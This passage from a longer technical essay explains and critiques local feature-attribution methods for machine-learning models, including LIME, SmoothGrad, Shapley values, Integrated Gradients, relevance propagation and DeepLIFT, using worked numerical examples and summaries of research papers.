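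The classifier correctly classified 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that one of its predictions was based on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this dataset that would not help it classify other posts.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the color of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

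### What the fit does with an interaction

A linear surrogate has no interaction term, so the way it is fitted determines whether an interaction affects its coefficients or only its error. In the worker's pay example, suppose we sample hours and bonuses independently and symmetrically around (2, 3), and let a and b be their deviations from that point. For any given a, positive and negative values of b cancel, so the interaction term ab is uncorrelated with both a and b. The best linear fit to ab is therefore zero. The surrogate's slopes are (4, 2) however wide the neighborhood is, and the whole interaction ends up in the error. If a and b both have standard deviation s, the typical error is s², which is 0.01 for s = 0.1 and 1 for s = 1.

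LIME's on-and-off features produce different results. Removing a feature here means setting it to zero, so there are four possible inputs. The pay is 8 with both features, 2 with the hours alone, and 0 without the hours. If p is the weighted share of copies in which a given feature is present, the least-squares coefficients without the complexity penalty are 2 + 6p for hours and 6p for the bonus.

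| Neighborhood of (2, 3) | Hours | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise of any width (slopes) | 4 | 2 |
| On and off, all four inputs weighted equally (p = 0.5) | 5 | 3 |
| On and off, σ = 1 (p = 0.73) | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| On and off, almost all weight on the intact input (p near 1) | 8 | 6 |

With equal weights, the surrogate splits the interaction equally, as Shapley values do. As the neighborhood narrows, the surrogate's coefficients approach the total effects. The width of the neighborhood therefore determines how the interaction is shared, a question the last section left open.

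### How the width changes the slope

Even a single feature can have several defensible slopes. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x)

at x = 0. It is a straight line with a slope of 1 plus a fast ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.1. Its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(100x), is 11 at zero.

Suppose we fit a line to the function's values at points a drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean x and standard deviation s. The slope of the best fit is

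E[(a − x)·f(a)]/s² = E[f′(a)]

where E means the average over the sampled points. The left side is the usual least-squares formula. The right side follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the Gaussian density at a is the density times −(a − x)/s². In other words, the fitted slope is the average gradient over the neighborhood. For the rippled line at zero, this average works out to 1 + 10·exp(−5000·s²).

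| Width s | Fitted slope | Share of the output's variance that the line reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.95 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 89% |
| 0.03 | 1.11 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 99.5% |

The fit is excellent at both ends of the table, where the slopes are about 11 and 1, and each slope describes the function accurately at its own scale. The first is the one to use for the effect of moving x by 0.001, and the second for the effect of moving it by 1. We therefore can't choose between these neighborhoods by their error, though we can use it to rule out others. At a width of 0.03, the line reproduces less than a fifth of the variance, so its slope is unreliable.

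The same identity connects two families of methods. SmoothGrad reduces the noise in gradients by averaging them over random inputs near the original, while LIME doesn't use gradients at all. Agarwal and colleagues studied a simplified version of LIME for continuous features, which draws Gaussian noise around the input and fits an ordinary linear model without bins, weights or a penalty. They prove that with enough samples it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, for any number of features. They also show that this explanation changes only gradually as the input changes, and more gradually for wider neighborhoods.

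Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on how many samples each method needs. SmoothGrad's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while continuous LIME's grows slightly faster than the number of features. They also tested both methods on small networks trained on one artificial dataset and two real ones, about company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two explanations nearly matched with about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds require. None of these networks had more than 15 input features, so the result is weak evidence about images.

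### LIME's default settings

The LIME software for tables of numbers gives explanations that are further from the gradient than those of continuous LIME. It divides each feature into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data. The surrogate's inputs then record only whether each sampled value falls in the same bin as the original value.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the scores that a slightly simplified version of this procedure gives when the model is itself linear. Each feature's score amounts to the model's true coefficient multiplied by a gap. The gap is the feature's weighted average over the samples inside the input's bin minus its weighted average over the samples outside it. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the gap depends on the bins and the width, and it differs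 between features.

Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight more features that the model didn't use. LIME gave the first two features scores of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both affect the model's output equally strongly. When the researchers changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's score fell to zero because its average inside the bin now equaled its average outside. They advise against reading much into the size of LIME's coefficients. They also show that the surrogate's prediction generally differs from the model's, even at the input being explained.

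This result is serious because the linear model is the one case where the right answer is known. Garreau and von Luxburg extend the analysis to the default software and to some nonlinear models in a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). Scores can still cancel out at certain widths. LIME also produces potentially misleading artifacts for decision trees and other models whose output is constant within each box of inputs. The explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in, so two applicants on either side of a bin's edge can receive quite different scores.

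Bins also reverse the usual effect of narrowing the neighborhood. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on a dataset of wines. At a width of 0.1, every feature got a score of zero. The first of Garreau and von Luxburg's papers explains why. When the width is very small, only samples in the same bins as the input carry any weight. These samples all give the surrogate identical inputs, so its best fit is a constant.

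A related problem affects images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME twice on one photograph, with 16,384 samples each time, and found that the overlap between the two sets of top-ranked patches was below 0.4, where 1 means identical sets. They attribute this to the weights LIME gives the altered copies of the photograph. At the default width for images, 0.25, a copy with half of 20 patches missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with one missing patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about 1 in 50,000 random copies is that close to the original. With weights this small, the data barely affect the fit, and the complexity penalty pushes every score toward zero.

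Tan, Tian and Li first modify LIME by building the weights into the sampling. The modified method keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and counts all copies equally. It converges to the same explanation as the original LIME and should need far fewer samples. They report stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples at the default width, while the original LIME's overlap was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000.

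But stability proves little at that width. By their formula, the chance of removing any given patch is about one in nine million. For an image with 20 patches, a run of 400 samples will almost always be 400 untouched copies, and runs on identical data give the same result whatever the model does. The underlying problem is the default neighborhood, which contains hardly anything except the original image. The repair makes more sense at σ = 1, where each patch has a 27% chance of removal.

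Their second repair changes the neighborhood. LIME's altered images are not really local, since a typical one's distance from the original is about 0.7 times the original's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). GLIME can instead add a little random noise to the image, so it needs no baseline, such as gray or black, to replace missing patches. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's surrogates at widths of 0.25 and 0.5 reproduced almost none of the variation in the network's output, and GLIME's reproduced more at every width. Ten people also rated how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their understanding, and gave GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. These ratings measure plausibility, so the fit to the network's output is the better evidence.

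### Eight methods and no best neighborhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear surrogate, including some whose inventors had quite different aims. The methods differ in the neighborhood they use and in whether the surrogate must match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Nearby inputs | What the surrogate matches |
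|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise of vanishing width | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Continuous LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features off, with less weight for more removals | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores) | Random features off, with weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |
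| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

On this view, explanation methods disagree about the same prediction partly because they approximate the model over different neighborhoods, and each can be accurate within its own.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the chosen kind could achieve over all possible inputs. For a linear model and linear surrogates, d is zero. By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is on one neighborhood, its worst error on some other neighborhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input on which the explanation does badly and building a neighborhood that contains it. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless one first specifies a neighborhood.

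The conclusion is sound, but the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighborhood can be anywhere, including among inputs that nobody would submit, so the theorem doesn't show that two reasonable neighborhoods of the same input will conflict. The rippled line is better evidence of such a conflict, because its slope changes from 11 to 1 within a distance of 0.1.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by whether the surrogate recovers the model exactly when the model is of the same kind as the surrogate. For the lender's linear model and the applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 30, gradients, SmoothGrad and continuous LIME return the coefficients, (0.5, −1). The other five return the coefficients times the input, (30, −30), when zero stands for a missing feature. Han and colleagues count this as a failure for continuous data, and it is one if the aim is to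 predict the model's output at other inputs. But 30 and −30 are correct if the aim is to find how much each feature contributes, measured from zero.

A worse problem with on-and-off sampling is that it can miss a feature's effect altogether. Take f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. The function is zero both there and when the feature is off, so the feature's score is zero, even though the output falls steeply as x rises from 1. Han and colleagues warn that this makes such methods unreliable for continuous features.

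Their experiments show that the neighborhood matters just as much when researchers compare methods. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they replaced the features with zero, the methods that scale the input or switch features off did best. When they added Gaussian noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of how to alter the inputs therefore largely determines which method does best in such a test.

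### Keeping only the slopes that agree

One response to conflicting slopes is to report only what they have in common. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called LINEX. LINEX draws several sets of nearby inputs, called environments, and fits a linear model to each in turn to reduce the error that the other models leave there. The explanation is the sum of these models. A cap γ limits the size of every coefficient.

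Suppose a feature's best slope is 3 in one of two environments and −2 in the other. The first model keeps raising its coefficient and the second keeps lowering its own, until they reach the limits γ and −γ and cancel. If the best slopes are 3 and 2, the first model still reaches γ, but the second settles at 2 − γ, so the sum is 2. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying conditions, LINEX always drops features whose slopes have opposite signs and otherwise reports the smaller slope. An ordinary fit would report something like the average.

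This caution suits someone who wants advice, since a bank should not tell one applicant to raise a figure and a nearly identical applicant to lower it. On the Iris flower data, LINEX reduced the average difference between neighboring flowers' explanations from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044, with about the same error (0.013 against 0.015).

LINEX's caution can also make it less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, its error was 0.100, compared with 0.001 for MeLIME, a LIME variant that samples more realistic inputs. On film reviews, the errors were 0.053 and 0.029, respectively. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that LINEX still highlights the salient parts of the clothing and that its lower accuracy may come from ignoring superfluous features. This defends the explanation's plausibility more than its faithfulness. If a feature's effect reverses close to the input, the model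 depends on that feature, and a score of zero hides that dependence from an engineer trying to understand the model.

### What makes a surrogate faithful

On this view, a local explanation is faithful when the surrogate has a low error over a neighborhood that its author has stated. The slope of 11 for the rippled line is correct or badly wrong depending on how far from the input the reader means to apply it, so a list of scores can't be checked unless the neighborhood is stated. The author should also measure the error on inputs not used in the fit, because a surrogate can fit its few samples well and the rest of the neighborhood badly. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that sets samples aside for this purpose.

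The fit also needs enough samples. If a method can generate unlimited artificial inputs for each explanation, getting enough only takes computing time. Some newer methods, such as MAPLE, instead fit every surrogate to the same limited set of real examples, giving more weight to those near the input. This avoids many off-distribution inputs, but a narrow neighborhood may contain hardly any examples.

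Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) analyze this trade-off in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. They measure how badly a surrogate fitted at a nearby point predicts the model's output on a real example. They prove that the average error on new examples is at most the average error on the examples used for fitting, plus a term that grows as the neighborhoods overlap less. With m examples, the measure of overlap in that term ranges from 1, when all the neighborhoods coincide, to √m, when none overlap and the bound is useless.

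In tests on several small datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which this measure grew only as about m to the power 0.2 while the surrogates stayed accurate. On most of the datasets, wider neighborhoods also narrowed the gap between the error on old and new examples. They recommend not shrinking neighborhoods too far, which is the opposite of what the calculus of smooth curves suggests. But the bound covers only the average explanation, not any particular one, and it guarantees nothing for images, where practical neighborhoods hardly overlap.

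A companion result gives a model a better guarantee of predicting accurately on new data if simple surrogates fit it well over wide neighborhoods. In a less technical account of this idea, Nagarajan and Li (2021) write that the more complex a function is, the smaller the neighborhoods in which a linear explanation can approximate it.

The surrogate's features also have to suit the question. A surrogate that uses image patches can't explain a judgment about color. With tabular LIME's four bins, an applicant can't learn what another thousand dollars of debt would do unless it moves her into another bin. She can learn this from slopes if a thousand dollars is within the neighborhood. A low error shows only that the surrogate behaves like the model, so suppressors still get weight unless a method such as PatternLocal corrects for them.

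A user may learn little even from a correct explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions, and counts an explanation as informative if it narrows that class down. The paper finds that common explanations are not informative with no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones, but become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. It also conjectures that a model can have useful explanations at every data point only if it is already simple.

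Gradients show why such assumptions matter. On its own, a slope of 11 at zero is compatible with almost any output at 0.1. If the user also knows that the slope changes by at most M per unit of x, the straight-line prediction at a distance h from zero is wrong by at most M·h²/2. For the rippled line, M is 1,000. At a distance of 0.001, the predicted change is 0.011 and the error is at most 0.0005, so the explanation is informative. At a distance of 0.1, the bound on the error is 5, although the output there differs from its value at zero by at most 0.2.

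## The view that an explanation divides the output among the features

A one-unit network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x has no effect there. Yet the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, and only x could have made that difference, since it is the only feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to argue against using gradients as attributions. The gradient of zero correctly describes the effect of a small change in the input, but it doesn't explain how the output came to be 1. A surrogate fitted close to x = 2 doesn't explain this either, because all the nearby inputs are also on the flat part of the function.

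Perhaps an explanation should divide the rise in the output among the features, as partners divide a profit. The shares would then have to add up to the whole rise, a requirement called completeness. Completeness matters most when people use the output itself, as an insurer does when a model calculates a premium from credit records.

People also like this view because they can derive the division from stated axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after they couldn't find an experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the input. For example, if erasing the top-ranked pixels lowers an image's score, the score may have dropped because those pixels mattered, or only because the altered image is unlike any in the network's training data.

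### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how a team should divide its earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. To apply the rule to a model, we treat the features as the team. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

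where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, we switch the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i's turn comes, and average over all possible orders. For the worker's pay, x1 + x1·x2 at (2, 3), this is the average over two orders that gave (5, 3).

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

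- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. But they also show that the other three axioms allow a rule that gives zero to dummy features and an equal share to all the rest. Applied to the lender's linear model, this rule would divide the applicant's shortfall of 10 points into −5 for income and −5 for debt, although her income was above average.

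Lundberg and Lee derive Shapley values from different axioms. The main one, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference as before, whatever other features are present. They also claim that symmetry is redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, disprove this with the product x1·x2·x3. A rule that always adds the features in the same order satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms but gives the last feature all the credit.

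The exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample of the sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear regression to copies of the input with some features switched off, but it gives a copy with k of the n features present the weight

(n − 1)/[C(n, k)·k·(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weights are largest for copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features. They are infinite for the intact input and for the copy with everything switched off, which forces the regression to match the model exactly at both and so guarantees completeness.

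### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline x′ to the input x together, in a straight line, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGi(x) = (xi − xi′)·∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

For the network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. For the worker's pay, the gradient at the point (2α, 3α) is (1 + 3α, 2α). Its average along the path is (2.5, 1), and multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives scores of 5 and 3, the same as the Shapley values.

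Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, or up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise developers to check that the scores roughly add up and to use more points if they don't. Shapley values average over many orderings of the features, and for a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, a single ordering of the pixels would take 10,000 runs of the network.

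The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then found that the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a picture that looks sensible, because they could check the explanation against the network's design.

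### What the axioms leave open

A straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. Every path gives complete scores, and so does every average over paths. Shapley values average the scores over all the paths that change one feature at a time. They match the straight-line scores for the worker's pay but often differ from them in other cases.

| Function, with a baseline of zero | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
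|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1·x2 at (2, 3) | 8 | (8, 6) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| x1²·x2 at (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | (⅔, ⅓) | (½, ½) |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | 216 | (540, 108) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

Gradient times input isn't complete. For the worker's pay, it gives the total effects, which sum to 14.

The product x1²·x2 shows why the complete methods differ. Shapley values depend only on what happens when each feature is fully on or fully off. The output is zero unless both features are on, so they get equal shares. Integrated Gradients also depends on the values in between, where the output is more sensitive to x1 because of the square, so it gives x1 a larger share.

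Sundararajan and Najmi show that Integrated Gradients is a limit of Shapley values. If we cut each feature's change into small steps and compute Shapley values with every step as a separate player, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution as the steps shrink.

Both methods satisfy completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity). With continuous features, infinitely many other methods do so too. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore need further axioms to single one out. Integrated Gradients is the only method that also satisfies proportionality, which requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features, their scores be proportional to their values. This is why it divides the 216 in the last row in the ratio 5 to 1. Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy demand monotonicity: if a model's output never falls as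 a feature rises, the feature's score should not fall either. (Each result also assumes that scores don't depend on the units of measurement.)

It's hard to give up either axiom. For min(x1, x2) with x2 = 1, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 0.9 at x1 = 0.9 but zero at x1 = 1.1, though the output has risen from 0.9 to 1. Shapley values would give x1 scores of 0.45 and 0.5. But a company that charges two clients for a service whose cost depends only on their total use might well prefer proportional shares. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice for the minimum "somewhat subjective", which seems right. The axioms rule out some methods and show which properties each method lacks, but they don't determine which division is fair.

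### Choosing a baseline

The scores also depend on whom we compare the worker with. If we use someone who works 1 hour with a bonus of 1 and earns 2, both methods give hours a score of 3 instead of 5, while the score for bonus stays at 3. The scores then sum to 6, the difference in pay.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could doctor a picture of a microscope to score zero for "elephant", and an explanation using that baseline would partly describe the microscope. For images, they use an all-black baseline. In the formula, a pixel that is black in the photograph then has xi − xi′ = 0, so its attribution is zero even if the network recognized the object by its dark parts.

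The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the credit or blame goes to things she can change. When no single baseline stands out, one can average the scores over many, such as a sample of past applicants.

Whatever the baseline, however, a feature's score does not tell a person how to change the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. The average output is 0. For a person with x = 1, the output is 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2. The person might conclude that raising x further would increase the output, but any change to x would lower it. Here the gradient, which is zero, is the better guide. A theorem about complete and linear methods shows that this problem is general.

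Users may not notice such limits. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's scores represent and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

### Passing the output back through the layers

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients treat the network as a function and ignore how it computes its output. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT instead pass the output back through the network one layer at a time, in a single backward pass, until all of it reaches the input.

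Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced relevance propagation for image classifiers. Each neuron receives some relevance from the layer above and divides it among the neurons that feed into it. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the governing principle as conservation: the relevance in every layer sums to the prediction score. One common rule, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies to classifiers of tissue images, is

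Ri = Σj [zij/(Σk zkj + ε·sign(Σk zkj))]·Rj

Here zij is what neuron i contributes to the input of neuron j, and Rj is the relevance of neuron j. Suppose the lender's unit max(0, x2 − 0.4·x1) has a relevance of 6 for the applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 30. Income contributes −24 to the unit's input and debt contributes 30, for a total of 6. With ε = 0, the rule assigns −24 to income and 30 to debt. The small number ε keeps the shares from becoming enormous when contributions nearly cancel, but some relevance disappears. With ε = 1, the shares are about −20.6 and 25.7, which sum to 5.1 instead of 6.

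Conservation alone guarantees very little. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that spreading the score evenly over all the pixels conserves it, and so does giving it all to the first pixel. They therefore derive the rules from calculus. They approximate each neuron's relevance by taking its slope at a "root point", a nearby input where the relevance is zero, and multiplying that slope by the distance to the actual input. For a picture of a building, a good root point for the whole network would be the same picture with the building blurred. Finding a root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, but for a single neuron a formula gives one.

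In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note that the original relevance rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. These rules therefore fail on 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the hidden unit outputs zero and passes no relevance back to x.

Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids this by comparing every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, the baseline. It replaces each slope with a multiplier, the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input, and multiplies these together from layer to layer. In the example, moving x from 0 to 2 changes 1 − x from 1 to −1, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = ½. The two subtractions each have a multiplier of −1, so the product of all three is ½. Multiplying this by the change in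 x, which is 2, gives x a score of 1.

This version, the Rescale rule, can still miss a feature. A network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), and the rule then gives all the credit to the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative inputs to each neuron separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive inputs before and after the negative ones, which is a small Shapley calculation inside each neuron. RevealCancel gives each feature half the credit for the minimum.

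Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on artificial 200-letter DNA sequences into which they had inserted patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences that contained both patterns, so both should get credit. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed TAL1 in these sequences, while RevealCancel didn't miss any strong TAL1 pattern. On handwritten digits, though, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input at finding the pixels that distinguish one digit from another. They take this as a sign that flat regions are not a common problem for that network.

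The price of working backward through the layers is that the scores depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

For every input, f and g give the same output. At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the function's gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation invariant if it always gives the same scores to networks with identical outputs, and they think every attribution method should have this property. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP also have it, while DeepLIFT and relevance propagation don't.

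The objection is strong if the explanation is supposed to divide the output among the features, because two lenders that make identical decisions would have to give their applicants different reasons. It is weaker if the goal is to learn how this particular network reached its answer, although neither method was designed for that.

### What an absent feature means

A fixed baseline is simple but arbitrary, so SHAP compares the output with the model's average output. To find v(S), SHAP needs the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models can't run on an incomplete input, so the missing features have to be given values.

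Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the known values, E[f(X) | XS = xS]. This average is hard to compute, so in practice they draw the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. They present this as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two calculations generally give different Shapley values when the features are dependent.

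In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. Their example has two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that uses only the first, f = x1. At the input (1, 1), the results are:

| How missing values are filled in | Nothing known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
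|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the known values | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| By conditioning on the known values | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

If a model uses only x1, but knowing x2 reveals x1, conditioning gives x2 half the credit. Janzing and colleagues reply that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find an input's effect, we should therefore set it directly and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, instead of conditioning on it.

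Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but conditioning also gave scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten of a patient's features the same score, because none of the patient's values then appeared in anyone else's record, and knowing any one of them identified the patient. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

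The case for conditioning is that filling in values independently creates inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose a model's features are x1, x2 and their product, x3 = x1·x2. Kumar and colleagues point out that drawing x3 separately will almost always give an impossible combination. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they affect the scores.

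Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how much this can matter. They generated data with 20 features that were normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. With independently filled values, between a quarter and two-thirds of the explanations failed this test, depending on the amount of noise in the data. Conditioning had a far lower error rate. Independent filling causes more errors because it mixes values from different records, which breaks the pattern among the features and creates new outliers.

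That is a serious failure for anyone who wants to know why the model flagged a record. Still, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distributions to condition on because they had generated the data themselves, an advantage that calculations on real data lack.

In another experiment, which is harder to judge, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. When values were filled in independently, the overall importance of sex fell to zero in the new network, but conditioning gave the two networks similar explanations. Frye and colleagues consider the zero misleading because the new network can infer sex from other features and is about as biased as before.

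Janzing and colleagues would presumably accept the zero, since the retrained network hardly responds to the sex field itself. We think each answer is right for a different question. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the field were removed needs the zero. A regulator investigating whether men and women with otherwise different records get different predictions needs to know that the other features carry the same information. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that the zero also makes deliberate deception possible.

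In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional Shapley values. So for an accurate model, conditional scores measure how informative each feature is about the outcome. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call being true to the data rather than to the model.

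Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Conditioning on every possible subset of d features requires estimating 2ᵈ distributions. The scores also depend on whether redundant features count as separate players. In the earlier example of a job and savings, an applicant with both was 0.75 above average, so each feature gets 0.375. Adding a second savings record that always matches the first raises the job's score to 0.417 and gives the two savings records 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, although no prediction has changed.

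*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that uses the probability density of the data, p, along with the model's output. Its scores sum to f(x)·p(x) − f(x′)·p(x′), so they don't divide the output itself. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditioning as standard and looks for better ways to estimate the conditional distributions, which are usually unknown.

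Integrated Gradients has this problem too. With a black baseline, its path consists of darkened copies of the photograph. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these less unrealistic than the mixtures of black and original pixels that Shapley values require, but if a network was trained on daylight photographs, its training data may include nothing like them.

### Reporting interactions as well

Even when the features are independent, a complete list of scores can fail to show what the model does. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets the score f(x)/d, whatever its value. For example, with two features, x1 = 100 and x2 = 0.01, the product is 1 and each feature gets ½. These scores correctly divide the output, but they would be the same if x1 and x2 were both 1.

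Within this view, the natural reply is to stop forcing interactions into single-feature scores and report them separately. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) do this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. A feature's score is itself a function of the input, so we can ask how much each feature contributed to that score. For two different features, the result is

Γij = (xi − xi′)(xj − xj′)·∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xi∂xj dα dβ

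Janizek and colleagues call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The method produces its own table, whose entries sum to the output minus the baseline output. The entries in each feature's row sum to that feature's Integrated Gradients score.

For example, a pretrained transformer language model classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence. A smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the smaller network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interaction between "not" and "bad" is evidence that the transformer had learned how negation works, which a single score per word could not show.

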